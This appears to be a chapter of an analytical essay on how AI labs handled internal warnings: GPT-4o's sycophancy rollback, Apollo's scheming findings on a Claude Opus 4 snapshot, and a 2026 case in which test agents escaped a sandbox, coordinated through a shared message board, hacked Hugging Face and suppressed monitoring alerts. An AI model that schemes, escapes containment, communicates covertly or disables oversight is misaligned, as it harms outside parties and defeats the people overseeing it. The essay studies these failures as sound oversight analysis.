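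Some employees had raised similar concerns much earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. She and others thought it was risky to let Replika, an AI companion app, use the technology. Colleagues argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Giving up one customer was probably easier than holding back an improvement to the company's main product.

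### Withdrawal, and what followed

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users complained immediately that ChatGPT was praising them too much. One asked mockingly whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

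Late on Sunday, staff changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Public complaints led the company to withdraw the new version within three days, though the testers had been unable to prevent its launch.

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, also had problems. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

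OpenAI promised several changes to how it releases models:

- It would treat faults in behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely.
- It would test for sycophancy before each release.
- It would give expert testers' impressions more weight in the final decision.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before everyone else.
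- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The company can therefore now block a release because of testers' judgement, even when the A/B results are good. But the testers did not gain a veto. The company still weighs their impressions against its measurements, as it did in April, and a future leader could weigh them the same way.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate what users told it. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at recognising signs of mental illness, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that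 set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, and daily use was one of the measures that had favoured HH.

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April, had sued it in August. In March, before the HH update, he had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide. OpenAI acknowledged after the suit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The Times found nearly 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of this harm.

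### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, to look for problems that Anthropic's own tests might have missed. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy saved partway through training. It placed the model in invented situations where deceiving people would help the model achieve a goal, and counted how often the model deceived them. Researchers call this behaviour scheming.

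Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report it published with the model on 22 May, quotes Apollo's conclusions. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. The snapshot also took more initiative in working against its developers' intentions, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

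Anthropic had already seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It thought the main cause was that the snapshot obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt far too readily. While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning examples that contained harmful system prompts. After they restored these examples and made several other changes to the training, the model very rarely followed such instructions.

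Anthropic also pointed out weaknesses in Apollo's tests. Most included an instruction to pursue a goal at any cost, and some used unconvincing details such as a firm called "SocialMedia Co." But Anthropic described the increase over its previous model as highly concerning.

Anthropic did not have results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied mainly on its own automated audit, in which one AI model held 414 conversations with Claude Opus 4 and another scored them for deception and other faults. Anthropic also asked employees to spend at least an hour each exploring near-final versions of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. They filed more than 100 formal reports, none of which raised a major new concern about the models' goals or values. Anthropic said this gave it "some weak assurance". It concluded that in situations like those Apollo tested, the final model now behaved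 much like other models already in use.

Apollo tested the released model afterwards. In Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), published four weeks after the release, it compared the two versions on seven tasks:

| What Apollo told the model | Tasks with less scheming than the snapshot | Tasks with more | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To pursue a goal above everything else | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
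| To pursue a goal, without emphasis, or no goal at all | 5 | 1 | About half |

The extra training had clearly helped when Apollo did not tell the model that nothing else mattered. Even then, the model schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, so Anthropic's conclusion was somewhat too favourable. The results in the first row, where Apollo did give that instruction, are harder to interpret. Apollo explains that the instruction makes it hard to separate a model's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so.

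### Should Anthropic have tested again?

A contributor to the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received such a warning and then didn't hire it again for the final version. The contributor thought companies that neither admitted such risks nor tried to reduce them were far worse.

*Notes on Claude 4 system card* gives a better reason for a second test. An obvious fault in an early version can hide subtler ones, because evaluators may blame the obvious fault for everything they see. Similarly, correcting the Mark 14 torpedo's running depth exposed its faulty exploders. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 while it still obeyed almost any system prompt, so another test would have been most informative after Anthropic fixed that.

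Anthropic (2025) stated in a later risk assessment that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests, so Anthropic may not have been able to repeat them by itself. Anthropic also described a fault that its own pre-release checks had largely missed. Claude Opus 4 would usually challenge a user's delusions at first, but in a long conversation it could begin to affirm them if the user kept insisting. The early checks had concentrated on the beginnings of conversations, and their results had been largely encouraging. Apollo's tests looked for scheming, so they would probably have missed this fault too.

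Apollo later had doubts about its advice. It had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or what safeguards the finished model would have, and had found ordinary behaviour hard to predict from artificial tests. It described the advice as a "soft recommendation" to investigate further and do more safety training before deployment, and said it was still unsure whether this had been overcautious. Anthropic did both before the release, so it largely followed the advice as Apollo later explained it.

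Apollo Research's warning deserved attention partly because Apollo doesn't object to every model. Its *Scheming research* summarises 16 pre-release assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, and in several of them Apollo found no more risk than in comparable models. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### An impression and a report

OpenAI's testers told their leaders little more than that HH felt slightly off. Nobody could correct that without first finding out what was wrong, so the leaders saw a choice between launching HH and holding it back. Apollo supplied measured rates and examples of the behaviour, so Anthropic could look for a cause. However, Apollo's experience shows that even a careful measurement doesn't settle whether a model is safe to release, because someone still has to judge how behaviour in an invented company relates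 to behaviour in a real one.

OpenAI could have checked its testers' impression with a sycophancy test. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. Users had a working version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, so holding one back for a few weeks would probably have done little harm. Under the stopping rule, a short delay to run such a test would have been worthwhile even if HH was probably fine. OpenAI's best counter-argument is that it could undo an update within a day or so, which made a mistake less serious than a failed launch at NASA. But that depends on noticing the fault quickly, and users noticed this one because it was so blatant, while the milder March version stayed in use.

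Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence of whether a company will accept a warning that is expensive to act on. Apollo objected to a version that was still in training, so Anthropic could agree without giving up a finished product. A bad result on the final model would have been much harder to accept, because it might have delayed Anthropic's most powerful model while the company was competing with OpenAI and Google. Apollo needed no more than four weeks after the release to test the final model and publish the results. Neither company has disclosed what a delay would have cost.

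The public knows about Apollo's advice because Anthropic published it. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic had released a full safety report at launch, while critics had faulted Google and OpenAI for reports that were late or missing. OpenAI also volunteered that it had overruled its testers, but only after the update had failed in public. If OpenAI had launched other updates against its testers' advice and nobody had complained, outsiders would probably never have found out.

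## OpenAI, May to September 2026: early signs that agents were leaving their test environment

AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the outside world. It had been able to undo the GPT-4o update of 2025 in about a day, but it could not undo the break-in.

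More than six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission. Two weeks before the break-in, on-call staff looked into an alarm about the same test and advised that the test did not need to stop. Neither sign seems to have reached the leaders who could have understood it. Separately, two employees had reportedly warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, but the warning led to no action.

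The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, which gives precise dates but few reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it contains none of the employees' reasoning, a serious gap when the question is why they decided as they did. OpenAI also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done.

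### Agents with impossible tasks

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests to learn which safeguards a model will need, and it switches off the existing safeguards so that they don't hide what the model can do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

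The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks. They looked for the answers elsewhere, and eventually reasoned that Hugging Face might have them.

Some of this behaviour had begun in training. On 12 May an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note in a shared internal service that supplied software to the agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. Although OpenAI had put the agents in separate environments, they could now exchange messages through this service. Of the ExploitGym tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

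OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report records no decision |
| 27 June | After an alarm, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and found agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
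| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the shared service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alarm, this time about activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping ExploitGym |
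| 20 July | Login details in the agents' files matched some that Hugging Face had replaced after its break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |

### The sighting in May

OpenAI's report does not name the team that saw the agents in May or say whether the team told anyone. The team may have kept quiet, or a manager may have heard about the sighting and not followed it up. The team may also have thought it had found a minor fault in one experiment.

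Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, says OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. This account combines two events a month apart. The only recorded advice to let ExploitGym continue dates from 27 June, and the people who gave it may never have heard about what happened in May.

The delay did more harm than in the earlier cases, because OpenAI was still training the research model. The Mark 14 torpedo did not get worse between 1941 and 1943 while the Bureau of Ordnance argued, but OpenAI's model was learning while the message board and the route to the internet were open. It earned rewards for correct answers, including some it got by cheating. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the agents had probed their surroundings more and more as the run went on, and that the serious kinds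 of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. If OpenAI had stopped the training in May, it would have had a less practised model to deal with in July.

### The advice of 27 June

The on-call staff have a reasonable defence. ExploitGym requires agents to behave like hackers, so an alarm about hacking is roughly what staff would expect from a test that is going well. Nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed. OpenAI also describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, so the staff had no earlier case to compare it with.

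But they had more evidence than the original alarm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one evaluation run in 50 will lead to a serious attempt to break out. If suspicious network activity is twice as likely in such a run as in an ordinary one, the alarm raises the probability from 2% to only about 4%. A message board shared by agents that should have had no contact is much stranger. If it is 50 times as likely in a run that will go wrong, finding it as well raises the probability from 4% to about 67%.

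Stopping would not have caused much delay either. When OpenAI halted its cyber evaluations in July, it resumed them in about two days. Delaying an internal test by two days would have been worthwhile at a probability far below 67%, and perhaps even at 4%, since the danger was an attack on somebody else's computers.

Without the staff's reasons, it is hard to say whether they misjudged the risk or thought stopping the test was someone else's decision. The report describes them as advising, which suggests that someone else could have overruled them.

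### The restart

The response on 5 July is harder to understand. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, yet OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". The leaders dealing with the outage therefore didn't know the most important fact about it, which others in the company already knew. This is filtering, though it could have happened without anyone hiding anything. The staff who looked into the June alarm had concluded that it didn't require action, and people seldom send a closed case to their superiors.

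The responders treated the outage as an ordinary security breach. They shut off the route the intruder had used, cancelled the agents' login details and reported the weakness to the software's supplier. These steps work well against a human intruder, who is then shut out, but here the intruders were the agents under test. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, with many of the tasks still apparently impossible, and an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 GMT on 8 July.

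OpenAI's explanation is that the behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it took expertise from several teams. A security engineer could repair a software weakness without asking why an agent had tried to exploit it. Similarly, in the Ajax case, officers in one chain of command thought a warning about vibration was the responsibility of another.

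OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin's headline makes a stronger claim, that OpenAI said the signals could have prevented the breach. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The events of early July support Sabin's wording. OpenAI responded before the breach, fairly quickly and with some skill, but the breach still happened because the company restarted the evaluation.

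OpenAI's leaders learned how serious the problem was only after an outside company had found the intruders and announced the break-in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that a staff member had messaged him directly to say he had never seen anything like it in his career, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

### Two employees and a release date

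The other warning became public on 29 September. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, described emails that two employees had sent to top executives months before the break-in because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the full text, which DT Next reprinted, the executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

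Two employees also told the reporters that staff had raised such concerns for months, and that each time managers brushed them aside or acted too slowly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, reportedly made many of the daily security decisions, and Altman was not closely involved. The article does not name the executives who answered the emails.

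Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article disclosed. But its reporters had seen the messages and did not rely only on employees' memories.

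If this account is right, it is a case of the deaf effect. The executives could say in their defence that the warning was general. Neither employee seems to have told them that an agent had escaped, and people who work on safety often ask for more monitoring, so a request for it is weak evidence of any particular danger. But the executives' reported answer was about the schedule, not about whether the monitoring was good enough. They could have checked that by asking somebody to look through a sample of recent tests. By late May such a search might well have turned up the message board.

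OpenAI's technical report largely supports what the employees said. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that it had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on its own staff's use of coding agents, rather than on research tests such as ExploitGym. After the break-in, OpenAI extended this monitoring to training and evaluation. The employees had asked for better monitoring of tests months earlier.

People outside the company also had trouble getting their warnings heard. In July researchers at Hacktron, a security firm, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private conversations. His report sat in the official queue until he contacted Stuckey and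 some friends at the company, who responded promptly. DT Next presents both stories as signs of a weak security programme. Wardle's also illustrates the value of a second, more direct way to report problems, although a researcher without friends at OpenAI would not have had one.

*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a later Reuters investigation, suggests that complaints about security went back years. Five people told Reuters that staff had taken concerns to top leaders and the board, some before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Most of these concerns were about spies and thieves, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. One concern closer to this case was that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change,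 according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of the investigation. OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems and regularly checks its internal tools.

These accounts suggest that OpenAI's executives rejected an important warning, but the accounts can't show how often executives did so, because employees have little reason to tell a reporter about concerns that somebody fixed.

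### Triggers, decision rights and half an hour

OpenAI announced three changes to how warnings reach people who can stop the work. One is a list, still being drawn up, of behaviours that staff must report, with a set response for each level of severity. It will include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get past a boundary. Another is to specify who has the "decision rights" to pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

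The third change is a rule about alerts. OpenAI uses automated monitors to check what agents do and to read the reasoning that many AI models write out before they act. When a monitor detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, it calls in staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment themselves. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

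This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced, and it will produce needless pauses. Suppose that monitors raise 100 severe alerts, that five are real, and that staff can clear 80 of the 95 false ones in half an hour. They then pause 20 times, 15 of them needlessly. But each of those 20 alerts has a 25% chance of being real, which is high enough to justify interrupting an experiment. The danger is that researchers with deadlines grow tired of the 15 needless pauses, and staff start declaring alerts false on weaker evidence.

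How much would these changes have helped in the summer?

- In May, a rule that staff must report unauthorised coordination would have given the internal team a clear duty to tell somebody. This is probably the most useful of the changes, because it doesn't depend on the team guessing how serious its discovery was.
- On 27 June, the result would have depended on what counts as a false alert. The activity was real. Staff who thought it was normal for a hacking test could still have called the alert false and let the evaluation run.
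- On 7 July, OpenAI would have needed approval from a designated person to restart. That helps only if the person knows about the message board.
- On 19 July, the half-hour rule would clearly have made a difference. The alarm went off at 12:03, and responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys.

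OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the agents' early activity and called in the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI is judging the system on the incident that prompted it to expand the system. Earlier detection would also address only part of the problem, because OpenAI already had enough time to act and used it badly. An older tool had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, and people had investigated it and found the right agents.

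The changes also do not deal with the two employees' emails. No monitor raised an alert about them, so no time limit would have started. An executive who gets a general warning that testing is unsafe can still answer that the release date comes first.

### The incident of 20 September

In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September and reports that OpenAI stopped the training run concerned. According to DT Next, when the company reviewed its records, it found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed. It then paused training of its most advanced models.

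In June, OpenAI saw agents misbehaving and kept the evaluation going. In September, it responded far more cautiously to a sign it had noticed, stopping the run and then pausing much of its other work. Its detection was still poor, though, and the half-hour rule doesn't help if nobody notices an escape.

More worryingly, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The torpedoes, seals and armoured vehicles in the earlier cases were often hard to test, but none of them could switch off the instruments. A rule that relies on an alert fails if agents can suppress the alert, so OpenAI needs some monitors that the agents cannot reach. Its August report promised several independent layers of detection, and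 METR will now assess its monitoring from outside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. The company had planned to release it in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

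OpenAI's leaders heeded this warning and gave up a planned release, a bigger sacrifice than Anthropic made when it accepted the warning about Claude Opus 4.

The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had better evidence than the testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update in 2025, and much better timing. Agents had attacked another company eleven weeks before, an agent had escaped again the previous week, and OpenAI had just paused its most important training. An executive who released the model and saw it misbehave would have had no excuse. In terms of the stopping rule, the personal consequences of a failure had become much worse, while a delay had become barely embarrassing. The decision shows that OpenAI's researchers can stop a release under those conditions, but they may find it harder after a quiet year, with a competitor ahead.

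KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly afterwards. The researchers said they feared the company would retreat from one of its safety commitments, and OpenAI denied that it would.

### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw those for 12 launches. He resigned in the autumn and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that the company's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*.

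Robinson's criticism also applies to the half-hour rule, since staff pause only after an agent has done something alarming. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wanted safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. He also argued that before developers build much more capable models, they need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is looking. Nuclear plants have alarms and shutdown rules too, but their designers don't expect to discover during operation whether the walls hold. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. If so, even a prompt decision to pause might not have been enough to stop it.

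Nuclear engineers and airlines relied partly on trial and error, since they learned many of their rules from accidents. Their industries show what trial and error can achieve when each accident is treated as a reason to change designs. Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but that the company moved too fast for this to be practical. OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It had done both in the previous few weeks or months, but only after agents had escaped.

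In November, Altman called the Hugging Face incident a complete mistake but defended OpenAI's general approach. He argued that some risks appear only when a system is used in the real world, so a company has to release its systems gradually and learn from the results. Brockman also defended the approach, saying that building in isolation and then switching on a finished system frightened him more, according to Infobae. This is a serious argument about releasing products, but it doesn't fit this case well because OpenAI never released the research model. Its staff learned what the agents were doing from internal tests in May and June, without needing any contact with the public, and the company failed to use what they had learned.

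### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. He called the break-in "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. The suit also alleges that OpenAI kept testing stronger models despite evidence that it could not reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

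OpenAI disputes this. Pusateri said that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published since July. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their own models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. These disclosures make it less likely that OpenAI's managers were uniquely careless, but they also weaken any claim that nobody could have expected such an escape.

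No court has yet tested the allegations. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that draws on NBC News, the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. This is the most useful allegation for judging OpenAI's leaders. If the case goes to trial, the state may obtain internal messages about the other incidents, which could show what the team that saw the agents in May wrote down and whom it told.

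## Independent testers, whistleblower protection and other ways around a manager

California's lawsuit may eventually show whom OpenAI's staff told about the escaping agents, but courts act only after harm has occurred. Protected channels can work earlier by letting people take a warning to someone it would not embarrass. Some channels rely on outside testers who look for faults, and others rely on employees who come forward.

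| Route | Who chooses the tester | What the tester may see | Who gets the findings | Who can stop the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pentagon's test office | The President, with the Senate's consent | Any Defense Department records the director thinks necessary | The Secretary of Defense and Congress | The Secretary or Congress |
| METR and Redwood's review of the July 2026 break-in | OpenAI | About 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from one week, and some staff | The public | OpenAI |
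| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with some exceptions | The public, after redactions | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | The public, after redactions | OpenAI |
| An AI company's employee | Nobody | Whatever the job involves | Managers, regulators or the public | The company or a court |

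None of these testers can stop the work. The Pentagon's office comes closest, because a weapon can't go into full production until the office has reported on it.

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a weapon in conditions like those of combat. Before that, the armed services both ran these tests on weapons they wanted to buy and reported the results themselves. They still run the tests, but the director must approve the plan for testing a major weapon and then report whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works.

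The Secretary of Defense can order a weapon despite an unfavourable report, but Congress, which pays for the weapon, also gets the report. In the Ajax programme, by contrast, several officers had to pass on the trials unit's objections before any minister saw them.

The office had no director until 1985. By then another tester, Colonel James Burton, was in trouble. Burton, an Air Force officer working for the Secretary of Defense, wanted to know what would happen to the soldiers inside a Bradley, the US Army's new infantry carrier, when an anti-tank weapon hit it. He proposed loading a Bradley with fuel and ammunition, as if for combat, and firing Soviet weapons at it.

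The Army preferred to shoot at components and partly loaded vehicles and calculate the rest. This was defensible, because a test on a fully loaded vehicle may destroy it and yield a single result, which depends on exactly where the round went in. Burton replied that a calculation includes only the effects that analysts already know about. In his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), which gives one side of a bitter argument, he says that in its early tests the Army used Romanian rockets with weaker warheads than Soviet ones and filled the vehicles' fuel tanks with water.

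The Air Force tried to transfer Burton out of Washington during the argument. Members of Congress intervened for him, and he retired in 1986. He was outside the Army, which protected him from the people whose vehicle he was criticising, but the Air Force still controlled his career.

Later that year Congress wrote his method into law. Before full production, the services must test major new vehicles and other crewed systems by firing at them the munitions an enemy is likely to use. The systems must be loaded with all the fuel and explosives they would carry in combat. The Secretary can waive the full test only by certifying to Congress that it would be impractical and unreasonably expensive, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to skip it.

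The Army gave later Bradleys more armour and linings to catch fragments. In the 1991 Gulf War, enemy fire destroyed only three Bradleys, while American fire destroyed 17. The Iraqi army fought too poorly to test the vehicle's armour much, so the low losses to enemy fire don't greatly help the case of either the vehicle's supporters or Burton, who could have argued that his tests had led to the improvements.

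The law protects the test office's right to report, but the Secretary of Defense, whose programmes it judges, decides how many people work there. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended support from the contractors who had done much of its analysis. He said the office was doing redundant work that the law did not require, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office's legal duties did not change, but with half the staff it has to watch fewer tests or examine each one less closely. It will probably miss some faults that a larger office would have caught before they reached the troops, even if nobody suppresses its reports.

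A separate law, the Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988, forbids reprisals against members of the armed forces who complain to Congress or to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside a department. Congress later extended this protection to reports to superiors in the chain of command. Inspectors general uphold only a small minority of the reprisal complaints they receive. Many of the rest may be unfounded, but a commander who wants to punish someone can usually find another reason for a poor performance report. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that investigations took 526 days on average, although the law allowed 180.

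This sort of protection does little to lower the risk that people weigh before reporting a problem. Suppose an officer thinks that a warning carries a 30% chance of ending her career, and that an investigator would restore it in one such case out of five. The law lowers her risk from 30% to 24%, and she may reasonably keep quiet at either figure.

### One week in July

AI companies have no equivalent of the Pentagon's office, so an outsider who wants to examine an incident needs the company's invitation. OpenAI invited Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The team was two METR employees and a Redwood contractor, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

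Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the independent researchers to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI also let them into its San Francisco offices for only a few days in July and August, according to The Indian Express in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The week chosen for review began ten days after on-call staff had advised letting the evaluation run, and six weeks after an internal team had first seen agents on the internet. It included the attack but almost none of the warnings. The reviewers could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's staff had let them continue.

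The narrow scope had some justification. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and three people who wrote 91 pages on one week could hardly have read two months of records with the same care. OpenAI also gave them the agents' raw reasoning, and METR called this "an excellent precedent" for such investigations. But a shortage of time doesn't explain why nobody independent later examined the earlier period.

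The reviewers had so much material that they needed AI models to help read it, and those models were similar to the ones under investigation. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' explanations, a problem that more access would not have fixed.

### Testers with a desk inside the company

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

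Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team such access. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to those publicly without revealing the redacted material.

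Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. Those on the lowest of its three levels of access investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.

Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since METR has disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

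In an earlier project, this kind of access let METR make a public criticism of Anthropic that an employee would have had trouble making. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, partly because AI was helping with the research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

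In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.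 That is a better reason than embarrassment, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. The public still has to rely on METR's word that the redacted evidence supports its conclusion.

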